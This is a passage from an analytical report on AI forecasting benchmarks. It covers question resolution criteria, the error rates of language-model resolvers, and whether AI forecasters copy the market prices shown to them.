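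Late resolutions usually matter less, because ForecastBench's provisional scores use the crowd forecast, which is usually close to 0 or 1 after a clear event. During a dispute, ForecastBench instead scores forecasts against the crowd's odds on the ruling. Statistics sorted by resolution date can also be misleading. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) labels its questions by the date Metaculus recorded a resolution or annulment, which may be well after the event.

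Karger and colleagues describe scoring rules for unresolved and officially resolved questions, but an annulled question is neither. It is fairest to drop it for every forecaster, because scoring it against the last price would reward forecasters for being close to the crowd on a question without an answer. A list of dropped questions would still be useful, which is why Bright Line Watch keeps annulled ones visible. A 50-50 ruling also needs a rule, because recording the outcome as 0.5 would give a forecast of 50% a perfect score.

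Karger and colleagues call a score definitive once the platform has officially resolved the question, but Metaculus and Manifold sometimes change a resolution afterwards. The leaderboard reflects the change only if the software keeps checking questions it has already marked as resolved.

### Rewriting the Iran question

More precise criteria could have prevented much of the argument over the Iran deal. Here is one possible version:

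> Will the US and Iran agree by 15 June 2026 to end hostilities with no expiry date?
>
> This question resolves Yes if both governments publicly confirm, by 23:59 UTC on 15 June 2026, that they have accepted a written text stating that hostilities between their armed forces have ended or will end. Otherwise it resolves No. The text must set no end date for this commitment and must not make it depend on later talks. Each confirmation must come from the country's president, its chief diplomat or its national security council, not from a mediator. The text counts even if it is unsigned or leaves sanctions or nuclear issues open. The resolver will read the versions the governments publish by 30 June. If neither publishes one, or if the two versions conflict on the end of hostilities, the question resolves No. New fighting after 15 June does not change the answer.

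These rules give an answer in each of the following cases:

| What happens | Resolution |
|---|---|
| Both sides confirm an unconditional end to hostilities but leave nuclear issues for later | Yes |
| They agree to a 60-day ceasefire | No |
| They agree to end hostilities only if later talks succeed | No |
| A mediator announces a deal, but Iran confirms it on 16 June | No |
| Both sides confirm a deal but never publish it | No |
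| They publish a qualifying deal, and fighting resumes in July | Yes |
| The fighting simply stops, without an agreement | No |

For the actual memorandum, the resolver would have to check whether the end of hostilities depended on the 60 days of talks. That still requires careful reading but is a narrower task than deciding whether the deal was "permanent".

The rules now take about 140 words, and some have little to do with peace. If there is a 20% chance of a qualifying deal but only a 70% chance that the governments would publish it in time, the best forecast falls to 14%. The question can also resolve Yes even if a new war starts soon afterward, or No even if the fighting has ended for good. Longer rules also take more work to apply, and Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

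A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says that Metaculus questions sometimes resolve against the obvious answer because of a technicality. The commenter also thinks that Manifold's questions are too vague on average, but that many people wouldn't bother to write questions if Manifold required as much precision as Metaculus.

Polymarket's follow-up question on Iran shows how narrow a precise question can become. Struct's *Will the US Iran deal be physically signed by June 30* (2026) reproduces rules that exclude electronic signatures but allow the two countries to sign separate documents, as long as both clearly accept the same agreement. A physical signature is much easier to judge than permanence, but few people outside the market would care whether the countries signed on paper or electronically.

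A question about military action would be more useful to a shipping company. In September 2026, Polymarket had contracts on whether the ceasefire would last until particular dates. Frances reports prices of about 97% for 25 September and 90% for 30 September. A single qualifying US military action would have settled them as No. The writer of such a question doesn't have to define "permanent", but does have to decide whether boarding a tanker or launching a cyberattack counts as military action.

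## Can language models resolve questions reliably, and what do their errors cost?

ForecastBench can take its answers from data publishers and forecasting platforms. FutureSearch's 1,499 questions had no such source, so in January 2026 the company had AI agents search the web and decide the answers.

### Three agents and a tiebreaker

Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question separately. Two had the same instructions and the third had a different version. If all three agreed, their answer stood. They disagreed on 131 questions (8.7%), which an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then decided. Bosse and colleagues report that it overrode the Gemini majority in 26% of these cases.

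The instructions told the agents to read the resolution criteria extremely literally and to look for the named source instead of stopping at a search snippet. Each agent had to write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question, and list every link and search it used. It also had to assume it had made one subtle mistake and describe what that might be. These requirements make a wrong answer easier for a person to spot.

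Gemini 3 Pro often didn't follow the instructions. It tended to accept Google's snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. The Gemini agents wouldn't have annulled any questions on their own, and all five annulments came from Opus. The published prompt may be part of the reason, because it mentions annulment but allows only Yes or No as the answer.

Opus saw only the disputed questions. If all three Gemini agents accepted the same bad source, no other model looked at their answer.

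### The human check

An expert forecaster then carefully resolved a random sample of 100 questions. The system had made four mistakes. One Yes should have been No, one No should have been Yes, and two questions it had answered should have been annulled.

Four in 100 is 4%, but Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The difference comes from their *uniform prior*, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the check. After k errors in n questions, the plausibility of an error rate r is proportional to r^k(1 − r)^(n − k), and the average of this distribution is

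(k + 1)/(n + 2).

The prior has the same effect as adding one error and one correct answer to the sample, so four errors in 100 questions give an estimated error rate of 5/102, or 4.9%. The interval contains the middle 95% of the distribution.

The same method gives a rate of 2.9% for wrong Yes or No answers alone, with an interval from 0.6% to 7.0%. At that rate, the full set would contain about 44 wrong answers, but anything from 9 to 105 is plausible.

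### Are the questions cleaner than Metaculus's?

Three questions in the sample needed annulment, which gives an estimated annulment rate of 3.9% under a uniform prior. Bosse and colleagues compare this with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, for which they cite no source, and conclude that their questions are at least as good as those written by people.

The interval for the 3.9% runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which barely includes the Metaculus figure. Under the same assumptions, there is about a 3% chance that the true rate is above 8%, so the sample favours FutureSearch.

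More seriously, the two figures may not measure the same thing. On Metaculus, many forecasters read each question and have a reason to complain about its faults, and some questions stay open for years, which gives sources time to disappear. The FutureSearch questions ran for about three months at most, and a single expert checked for faults. Outside experts reviewed some of the questions before resolution and rejected 8.1% of those as flawed, almost exactly the Metaculus rate.

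The resolver annulled 0.3% of the questions, but this rate is a poor guide to how many needed annulment. If 3.9% needed it, that is about 59 questions, and the resolver annulled only five. The other 54 or so would have received a Yes or No that nobody could justify. In the human sample, the resolver annulled one of the three bad questions, but that was probably luck, since a random sample of 100 questions would usually contain none of the five annulments.

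### Proving that nothing happened

For many questions, a No answer requires evidence that something didn't happen. Such evidence is easy to find for a US attack on Greenland, because every newspaper would report one. Bosse and colleagues contrast this with a question on whether the EU or Italy would formalise financing or publish a tender for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman undersea cable. Either step could happen without any news coverage.

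Suppose an event had a chance p of happening, and a search would find evidence of it with probability r if it did happen. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance that the event happened is

p(1 − r)/(1 − pr).

Suppose an event has a prior probability p of 30% and a search finds no report of it. The probability that it happened anyway is 0.4% if the search finds 99% of such events, but 18% if it finds only half. An agent that answers No whenever it finds nothing will almost always be right with the first search, but wrong about one time in six with the second.

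Sometimes the evidence exists but a search engine doesn't show it. One question was whether OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, would add at least five Venezuela-related people or organisations to its sanctions list under either of two executive orders. Answering it means searching a database, since a lack of Google results doesn't show that OFAC added nobody. The Gemini agents got it wrong. Agents also have trouble with pages that load content only after a click, and with finding exact values in long PDFs. They usually succeed anyway because other websites repeat most of the important figures, though they sometimes misread those websites.

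Web pages can also change between the deadline and the resolution. Another question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 grants from a road-safety programme on its awards pages between 15 October and 31 December. Gemini 3 Pro looked at the page in January, saw a "last updated" date within that period and gave its answer. Opus did better. Depending on the prompt, it either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or found copies from the right period in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages.

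### How random errors affect scores

Let a be the distance between a forecast and the true outcome, so that the Brier score is a². A forecast of 80% for an event that happens has an a of 0.2. If the resolver gives the wrong answer, the distance becomes 1 − a and the score becomes (1 − a)². When this happens at random on a share e of the questions, the expected score is

(1 − e)a² + e(1 − a)² = a² + e(1 − 2a).

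Averaged over all questions, the score rises by e(1 − 2m), where m is the forecaster's mean absolute error, the average of a. Here is the effect of getting 2% of the answers wrong:

| Forecaster | m | Score with correct answers | Score with 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Always 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The gap in score between the perfect forecaster and the one who knows nothing falls from 0.25 to 0.23, or by 8%, because the errors worsen only the perfect forecaster's score.

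Among well-calibrated forecasters, every gap shrinks by the same proportion. If events with a forecast of f happen with frequency f, the expected absolute error is 2f(1 − f), exactly twice the expected Brier score of f(1 − f). Writing B for the score with correct answers and replacing m with 2B gives

B + e(1 − 4B).

Any difference between two such forecasters is therefore multiplied by 1 − 4e, which is 0.92 when e is 0.02. Assuming good calibration, error-free resolutions would have increased Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 from 0.015 to about 0.016 and lowered Gemini's score from 0.134 to about 0.124. Random errors at this rate barely affect a ranking, but they make every good forecaster score worse.

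### When missed events count as No

Resolution errors can be systematic. If an agent treats a lack of evidence as a No, its mistakes will mostly be on events that happened but that it missed. For a forecast f on such an event, the Brier score changes from (1 − f)² to f², a difference of 2f − 1. A forecast of 80% therefore scores 0.60 worse than it should, and a forecast of 20% scores 0.60 better.

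Suppose 300 of 1,000 events happen. Forecaster A gives 80% to each event that happens and 20% to each one that doesn't. Forecaster B leans towards No, giving 60% to the events that happen and 5% to the rest. The resolver misses 30 of the 300 events.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers correct | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 30 events wrongly resolved No | 0.058 | 0.056 |

B now scores better than A, even though A is the better forecaster. If the resolver had instead got a random 3% of all the answers wrong, A would still have led, by 0.058 to 0.070.

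The human check found one wrong answer in each direction, so it can't show whether FutureSearch's resolver leans towards No. Other work suggests that the risk is real. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three language models the same search results for 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. In four failures that Kota describes, the correct answer was Yes and all three models answered No. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. The search returned ten articles about the season's hosts, none of which mentioned him. Another was whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 in 2025. The search found only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models took the lack of later figures as evidence that the index hadn't reached that level. Four examples can't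 establish how common such errors are, but all four are consistent with a bias towards No.

Missed events can't explain much of why FutureSearch's forecasting models gave average probabilities of 37% to 42% when only 29% of the questions resolved Yes. To raise that share to 37%, about 117 of the 1,058 Noes, or 11%, would have to be wrong. At that rate, the expert should have found about eight such errors in the sample of 100, which probably included about 70 Noes, but found only one.

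### Other resolvers

Kota's best single model agreed with Kalshi's official resolution on 82.4% of the questions. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket questions that traders had disputed and compared the models' answers with the final decisions of UMA's token holders. Kota also cites a 2025 test by Chainlink Labs, a blockchain company, on Polymarket questions that each had more than $100,000 in trading.

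| Resolver | Questions | Agreement with the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's agents | 100 from its own set | 96% |
| Best of three single models | 1,189 from Kalshi | 82.4% |
| Majority vote of the same three | 1,189 from Kalshi | 82.9% |
| Five models with web search | 259 disputed on Polymarket | 71% to 90% |
| Chainlink Labs' system | 1,660 from Polymarket | 89.3% |

The questions differ too much to rank the systems by these results. Kota's models also had a harder task, because they received the results of one fixed search and had to answer Yes or No even when those results were useless, whereas FutureSearch's agents could keep searching and open pages. Accuracy also varied by subject. Kota's most accurate voting method got 93% of sports questions right but only 58% of company questions, and the Chainlink system ranged from 99.7% on sports to 84.3% on politics.

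An error rate of 17%, like that of Kota's majority vote, would seriously damage a benchmark. If the errors were random, they would shrink the score gaps between well-calibrated forecasters by 68%.

The figures from Wen and colleagues measure agreement with UMA, whose voters can be wrong, rather than accuracy. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the vote, but a web search could still return a page that reported the result. They ran each model three times. The weakest, an OpenAI search model, disagreed with UMA on 74 of the 259 questions but gave the same answer every time on 223. It therefore repeated at least 38 of those disagreements in all three runs, which suggests that asking the same model again is a poor way to find its mistakes.

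### When the resolver also forecasts

Gemini 3 Pro was both the top forecaster and the main resolver in FutureSearch's test. Suppose a share e of the resolved answers were wrong, and Gemini gave those wrong answers an average of d more probability than GPT-5 did. The errors would then shift the gap between the two models by 2ed in Gemini's favour. If 2% of the answers were wrong, d would have to be about 38 percentage points to account for Gemini's whole lead of 0.015. That seems implausible, especially as Gemini based its forecasts on GPT-5's research. If 7% were wrong, which is the top of the interval for the error rate, 11 points would be enough.

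A search engine shared by forecasters and resolvers could matter more than a shared model. FutureSearch's forecasters searched Google in October, and its resolvers searched Google in January. If Google doesn't show the page with the cable tender to either of them, the forecaster sees no sign of progress and gives a low probability, and the resolver answers No. The missing page improves the score of every forecaster that relied on Google.

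Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, sent questions to four commercial search services under the same search plan and found that any two services returned few of the same pages. Changing the service altered a forecasting model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the models. They studied forecasting, not resolution, but a resolver that uses a different service from the forecasters would be less likely to miss the same pages.

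### Voting, archives and human audits

Voting is inexpensive but works well only if the models make different mistakes. If three models were each right 82% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 91% of the time. Kota's vote was right only 82.9% of the time, half a percentage point better than the best single model. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time. All three had read the same search results, so they all lacked any information those results left out.

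Giving one Gemini agent different instructions helped FutureSearch a little. The two identical Gemini agents disagreed on 70 questions, while the third disagreed with each of them on about 100. Using a different model added something that extra Gemini agents couldn't, since only Opus annulled any questions. Running Opus on every question, not just the disputed ones, would cost more but would also check the answers the Gemini agents agreed on.

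Debate between the models is probably less harmful than it looks. When Kota let them read each other's reasoning and reconsider, accuracy fell to 76%, which Kota blames on confident models persuading others to accept wrong answers. But the models changed only 88 individual answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, which can't explain a loss of about 80 questions. Something else must have differed between the two tests, because even where all three models had agreed before any discussion, they were right only 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the test without debate.

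Disagreement among the models is more useful as a warning that their answer may be wrong. In the test without debate, the majority was right on 58% of the questions that split the models. All three agreed with high average confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. A benchmark could accept those answers and have people resolve the rest. Kota also recommends letting models answer that the evidence is insufficient, as UMA's resolution bot can by answering "Too Early".

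Some benchmarks drop questions that they cannot settle. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* drops any question whose outcome nobody can establish. Chandak and colleagues kept only the 85% of their draft test questions that a model with web search could answer. Paleka and colleagues discarded 2,095 of 4,763 questions after an AI search service had checked them, including those where the service contradicted the existing answer. This makes the remaining answers more reliable, but it favours well-reported events. For example, if 30% of 1,000 events happen, and a resolver can confirm 95% of the Yes answers but only 70% of the No answers, then 37% of the remaining questions resolve Yes. A forecaster whose probabilities were accurate for the original questions will look biased towards No.

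Archiving the evidence solves the problem of the road-safety grants. If the software saves the named source at the deadline, later changes to the page can't affect the answer, and anyone can check it. The date on a live page isn't a substitute because, as Tao and colleagues point out, a website may turn a preview of a game into a report of the result and keep the original date. Saving a page takes very little work, but for a database like OFAC's, the software also has to run the right search and save the results.

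Human audits catch the widest range of errors but take the most time. FutureSearch's expert, working with AI assistance, took an average of 13 minutes to resolve each question carefully, and up to 55 minutes for some. At the average rate, all 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours. The 131 disputed ones would take 28 hours, but checking only those would miss every error on which the agents agreed. In Kota's test, 56% of the majority vote's errors were unanimous.

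A sensible compromise would be to check every disputed question and a random 100 of the others, which would take about 50 hours in total. Errors are most concentrated in the disputed questions, and the random sample would give a rough estimate of how many errors remain among the others and whether they lean towards No. Checking 400 random questions would take 87 hours, but if an expert again found errors in 4% of them, the interval would narrow to about 2.5% to 6.4%.

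## Do AI forecasters copy the market prices they see?

Even with clear questions and correct answers, a benchmark doesn't show how a forecaster arrived at its probabilities. On ForecastBench's tournament board, a system can do well on market questions by submitting the freeze value unchanged.

### How an older model came first

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the top language model on the tournament board's market questions, even though OpenAI had released it in February and several newer models had joined the board since. Bastani and colleagues compared its forecasts with the market prices in its prompt and found a correlation of 0.994. GPT-4.5 had given exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median gap was 0.5 percentage points. They concluded that GPT-4.5 and several other models were simply copying the prices.

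The small median gap is stronger evidence of copying than the correlation. A forecaster who moved every price halfway towards 50% would have a correlation of 1 with the market but would answer 70% when the price was 90%. Rounding may explain some of the forecasts that didn't match the price exactly, such as 36% for a price of 36.4%.

Copying worked because the prices were accurate. If the price m is the true probability, a forecast f has an expected Brier score (f − m)² worse than the price's. A gap of 0.5 percentage points worsens the expected score by only 0.000025. A newer model that does its own reasoning and differs from the price by 10 points scores 0.01 worse on average, which is about eight months of progress at the rate FRI measured for market questions on this board (0.015 a year). Unless a model has information that the price doesn't reflect, its rank depends on how closely its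 forecasts match the price.

On the baseline board, where models get neither market prices nor tools, scores on market questions improved more than twice as fast, by 0.036 a year. Older models there can't make up for weaker forecasting by repeating a price, so the newer models' advantage is easier to see. Some of that advantage may come from more recent training text rather than better reasoning, since baseline models can't look up the news.

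### The same questions with and without the price

FRI runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 runs. The median Brier Index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The price improved the score in 29 of the 30 runs. Both forecasts in a pair answer the same question, so differences in difficulty can't explain the improvement.

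Dominus is a pseudonym, and the figures come from a forum post, although the code is public. The peer-reviewed ForecastBench paper includes a smaller comparison of the same kind. In July 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 76 market questions with and without the market price, under the same instructions. Karger and colleagues report that the price improved its Brier score from 0.133 to 0.107.

Both sources show an improvement, but they differ on its size. A Brier score of B gives a Brier Index of 100(1 − √B), so indexes of 51.5 and 68.1 correspond to difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of about 0.235 and 0.102. This improvement of 0.13 is five times the one in the paper.

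One likely reason is how out of date the models were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had come out only a month before the July 2024 round, so it had missed little news. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, shows how much missing news can matter. With neither search nor prices, the model scored 0.116 on the market questions from July 2024. On 64 markets that closed in August 2025, the system without search scored 0.361, far worse than always answering 50%.

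A market price can make up for news missing from a model's training text. On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, and the market's odds of a release that year jumped to between 95% and 99%. Training text that ended in May wouldn't include the announcement, but a price of 97% would give a model almost all the information it needed to forecast the release.

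Even when shown the market price, most models forecast less accurately than the price itself. Dominus calculates that submitting the shown price unchanged would have earned 70.9 on the Brier Index, compared with the models' 68.1. On the July 2024 questions, Alur and colleagues put the market's Brier score, where lower is better, at 0.097, compared with Claude's 0.107. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which ranked below Claude overall, scored 0.096 and 0.095 on market questions when asked for a probability without reasoning first. The typical model apparently adjusts the price rather than copying it exactly, and on average the adjustments make the forecast worse.

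### Four ways a price can reach a model

The most obvious place for a model to get a market price is its prompt, but it can also get one from a search, a news article or its training data.

A system with web access can open the market's page on the due date and read the current price, which is more accurate than the freeze value. Over 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.077 for the due-date price and 0.084 for the freeze value. Bastani and colleagues expect that more capable models could look for relevant markets without being asked.

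Journalists also report market odds, so a system can learn the price without visiting the market. In their tests, Alur and colleagues blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets, but blocking those sites doesn't remove a line such as "traders put the chance at 80%" from a news story.

Prices in training data are even harder to exclude. Paleka and colleagues cite a Manifold question on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, and a model trained on the question's page may have learned both the odds and the arguments. Two models with the same cutoff may also have been trained on different amounts of this material, which makes comparisons between them less reliable.

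On slow-moving questions, it hardly matters that a price learned in training is out of date. For example, ForecastBench's September 2025 round included a market question on whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, for which a year-old price would probably still be a good guide.

Removing the price from the prompt leaves the other three routes open. The baseline board also excludes search and news articles, but it can't exclude information from the model's training data.

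ForecastBench's provisional scores make copying even more attractive. These scores depend on the latest crowd forecast, and Paleka and colleagues point out that a system could therefore get an almost perfect score by finding the market and copying its price. Suppose the price is 30% and stays there, but the true chance is 45%. A copier gets a provisional score of 0, while a forecaster who correctly answers 45% gets 0.0225 (lower is better). After resolution, their expected scores are 0.270 and 0.2475, so the better forecaster wins on average, but a question about 2030 takes years to resolve.

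### Why a forecast near the price may not be a copy

Dominus examined 531 sets of forecasts, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. The forecasts' correlation with the market price was above 0.95 in 77 sets and above 0.99 in nine. Among the top 30 entries, an anonymous system called red-lizard gave forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of questions, and another, blue-turtle, did so on 58%.

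These figures don't prove that either system copied the market. Many market questions have nearly certain outcomes, and independent forecasters will often agree on those. If the market puts the chance of a Mars landing at 0.8%, a forecaster who has never seen the price might well answer 1% and count as a match.

Good research also moves forecasts towards the price, because traders and forecasters read the same news. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,750 questions from markets that were still open. They didn't show it the prices, and they blocked the main market sites. Search reduced the mean squared gap between its forecasts and the prices from 0.091 to 0.052, which means the typical gap fell from about 30 percentage points to 23. The experiment can't show whether the system reached the same conclusions as the traders or read articles that quoted the odds.

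It is also unclear whether the best-performing systems copy market prices. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that Cassi AI's system was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The system retrieves up-to-date information, but the institute did not say in the announcement whether this includes market prices. Good Judgment complained that nobody had explored whether such systems forecast independently or merely combine prices in a more complicated way. Comparing Cassi's score with the market price's score would help, because a system that only repeated the price could not outscore it.

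A more direct test of copying, which none of these studies tried, would be to change the displayed price at random. If raising it by 20 points raises the forecast by 18, the price has a weight of 0.9 in the forecast. The test would measure how much a model relies on the price, but not whether it is wrong to do so.

### The case for using prices

A forecaster whose only task is to be accurate should take the price into account. Suppose its own estimate and the market price both differ from the true probability by random, independent errors, with variances s² and t². The most accurate weighted average gives the price a weight of

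s²/(s² + t²).

If the forecaster is typically off by 20 points and the market by 5, the price gets a weight of 400/425, or 94%. A forecaster whose own estimate is 50% should then answer 31% when the price is 30%. That answer would look like copying to anyone comparing forecasts with prices, even though the forecaster calculated it from both its own estimate and the price.

The superforecasters also used prices. All 90 market questions in their set came with a price, and Dominus quotes from one explanation, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Paleka and colleagues think people differ from models mainly in their incentives, because people on forecasting platforms are trying to beat the crowd. They suggest giving models the price openly and measuring how much the models improve on it.

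Alur and colleagues tested every combination of price and search on the July 2024 market questions. The market price alone scored 0.096.

| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

With both search and the price, the system did much better than the price alone, so it wasn't just copying the price. These questions were about past events, but the researchers estimate that only about 1.65% of the search results revealed later information. Search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it, which doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that knowing the price greatly reduces the benefit of search. On these questions, the price and the news seem to have provided largely different information.

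Alur and colleagues also combined the system's forecasts with market prices afterwards, choosing the weights that gave the best Brier score. They used 322 actively traded markets on politics, economics and technology, with five dates for each. The market alone scored 0.111 and the system alone scored 0.126, but a combination with about two-thirds of the weight on the market scored 0.106.

A forecaster that loses to the market can improve it in this way if the two make different mistakes. Let w be the weight on the system, B_f and B_m the Brier scores of the system and the market, and D the mean squared gap between their forecasts. The combination scores

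wB_f + (1 − w)B_m − w(1 − w)D.

If a system copied the market perfectly, the mean squared difference between its forecasts and the market prices (D) would be zero, and combining the two would not improve the score. The reported scores imply that D was about 0.045, a typical gap of 21 percentage points, so the system was forecasting quite independently of the market.

On the July 2024 questions, adding the market price to the system's forecasts made their score slightly worse, from 0.075 to 0.079. This isn't surprising, because the version that scored 0.075 had already seen the price.

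### Asking a model to revise the price

A model may use a market price better if its instructions explain how. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 856 Kalshi contracts, each on whether a company would say a particular word during its next earnings call. A week before each call, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 received recent news and the transcript of the previous call. In one version, the market price was just another item in the prompt. In another, the instructions told the model to treat the price as a baseline and update it using the evidence.

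| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without news, transcript or price | 0.264 |
| GPT-5.1 with news and transcript | 0.199 |
| The same, with the price as plain information | 0.167 |
| The same, with the price as a baseline to update | 0.147 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% market price, 30% updated baseline | 0.139 |

GPT-5.1 didn't copy the market price when the prompt gave it simply as information, because copying would have matched the market's score of 0.140. Telling the model to treat the price as a baseline and update it closed three-quarters of the gap between its score and the market's, but its changes still made the forecasts less accurate than the price on average.

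Kim and colleagues also found 70 contracts on which the updated forecast and the market price fell on opposite sides of 50%. The market was closer to the outcome on 42 of them. When the price was between 50% and 70%, the model was closer on 22 of 38 contracts, which could easily be luck. On the other contracts, it was closer on only 6 of 32. At least on questions like these, when a model's forecast contradicts a confident market price, the market is usually closer to the outcome.

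The combined forecast's lead of 0.001 over the market is too small to rely on. The paper reports no margin of error for its main results, and its 856 contracts came from only 70 earnings calls, so their outcomes are not independent. It also gives the market's score as 0.140 in its tables but 0.144 in its text. One author works for Kalshi.

### The Financial Times test on interest rates

In July 2026, the Financial Times published a comparison of how an AI forecasting system, the market and Good Judgment's superforecasters did on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment says the test covered past decisions since November 2024, with controls to keep out later information. The AI system did about as well as the market. Good Judgment quotes the newspaper's conclusion that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

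The system's explanations show that it used market prices. It wrote that its forecast for the April 2026 meeting "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it named Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which calculates probabilities from the prices of interest-rate futures. A forecast that matches the market isn't evidence of independent skill if the system had already read the market's odds.

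But the system didn't just repeat the market odds. Before the September 2025 meeting, it put the chance of a rate cut below 90% for a while, when the market was in the low 90s and the superforecasters were at 100%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates. If the three forecasts were 88%, 92% and 100%, their Brier scores would be 0.014, 0.006 and 0. The Federal Reserve normally decides on rates eight times a year, so the test can't have covered more than about 14 meetings. With so few meetings, gaps this small are weak evidence of which forecaster is better.

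The superforecasters have a longer record on these decisions. Good Judgment's *'Superforecasters' tend to beat the market* quotes Financial Times journalist Joel Suss, who found that the superforecasters beat the futures market in 2023 and 2024 and were still ahead in 2025. This suggests people who can see market prices can sometimes improve on them.

Good Judgment goes further and argues that an AI system anchored to market trackers can't avoid following markets when they overreact. It cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, after which traders stopped expecting further rate rises but the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts. The superforecasters were right, but Good Judgment doesn't report any AI forecasts from that time. A system that uses prices as one piece of evidence could also learn to give them less weight during a panic.

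### Showing, hiding and blocking prices

The options differ in which routes they leave open and in what a good score means.

| Design | Routes left open | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Show the price | All four | The system uses the price well, and may add to it |
| Hide the price but allow search | Search, articles, training | The system finds useful information, possibly including the price |
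| Hide the price and block market sites | Articles, training | The system researches and judges well, with some help from quoted odds |
| Hide the price and allow no tools | Training | The model reasons well from what it already knows |
| Use questions without a market | Prices of related events | The system can forecast without a crowd to follow |

Showing the price takes little effort and gives everyone, including the human forecasters, the same starting point. It also reduces the advantage of entrants who collect prices themselves. Karger and colleagues worried about this advantage from the start, so their original rules replaced a missing forecast on a market question with the crowd forecast from the due date, so that nobody would gain by scraping the market's website. However, showing prices can give models of very different ability similar scores.

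If a benchmark hides the market price but allows search, its results are hard to interpret, because a system may score well either by researching the event or by finding the market price.

Blocking market sites would help prevent copying, but only an evaluator who controls the system can enforce a block. ForecastBench's tournament entrants download the questions, run their own systems and upload the forecasts, so FRI can't check what those systems read. Removing every article that quotes the odds would also remove some of the best reporting on the event.

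The inputs to a model without tools are easy to control, but the model has no information about recent events. A low score may mean only that its training text is old.

An evaluator can learn more by running the same system with and without the market price, as FRI does with its own models. This requires only one extra set of forecasts, and the difference between the two sets shows how much the system depends on the price. For outside entries, FRI would have to trust each team to keep the price out of the second run.

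Betting real money is another option, because a forecaster that always agrees with the price has no reason to trade. FutureSearch bets on Kalshi when its AI system disagrees with the market. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September 2026. That is encouraging, but a few months of profit could be luck, and the article doesn't give the number of bets.

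AI forecasters have no direct price to copy on questions without a market, such as most of those that FutureSearch's agents wrote. Related prices can still help. For example, a system asked whether Spain's bond yield will be below France's can look at the bond market. Evaluators also have no crowd forecast for judging how difficult the questions were, so they have to recruit human forecasters or build a statistical baseline. The extra work may be worthwhile, because anyone can look up a market price for free, so an AI forecaster is most useful on questions that don't have one.

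## How can one tell whether a forecast adds anything to the market price?

The obvious baseline for a forecaster that has seen a market price is the score it would get by submitting that price unchanged. FRI doesn't show this baseline on ForecastBench's leaderboard, but Dominus has calculated it from the scoring code. The calculation depends on the Brier Index, the 0–100 scale on which FRI now reports its results.

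### From the Brier score to the Brier Index

When FRI introduced the index, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086, and few people could say whether that was good. Kučinskas and colleagues take the square root, which turns squared probabilities back into ordinary ones, and then flip the scale so that higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

The square root of 0.086 is about 0.29, so the superforecasters' index was about 71. Someone whose forecasts were off by 29 percentage points on every question would get the same score. The index measures the size of a forecaster's errors, not the percentage of correct answers, so a forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't scores 51, despite being on the right side of 50% every time.

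Kučinskas and colleagues write that the index is strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, which is strictly proper. A reader commenting under their post rightly doubts this. On a single question the index is 100(1 − |f − o|), which is the linear scoring rule and rewards exaggeration. ForecastBench avoids this by averaging the Brier scores first and taking the square root once. Over many events with a true chance of 70%, an honest forecaster then gets an index of about 54, and one who always answers 100% gets about 45. If the index were instead averaged question by question, the honest forecaster would get 58 and the other would get 70.

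The square root also changes the shape of trends. Using the same straight-line method for both, FRI projected that AI systems would catch up with the superforecasters in March 2027 on the Brier score and in May 2027 on the index.

### The price-copying score

On market questions, the tournament board first subtracts the Brier score of the due-date price. With a forecast f, a due-date price m and an outcome o, the adjusted score is

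(f − o)² − (m − o)².

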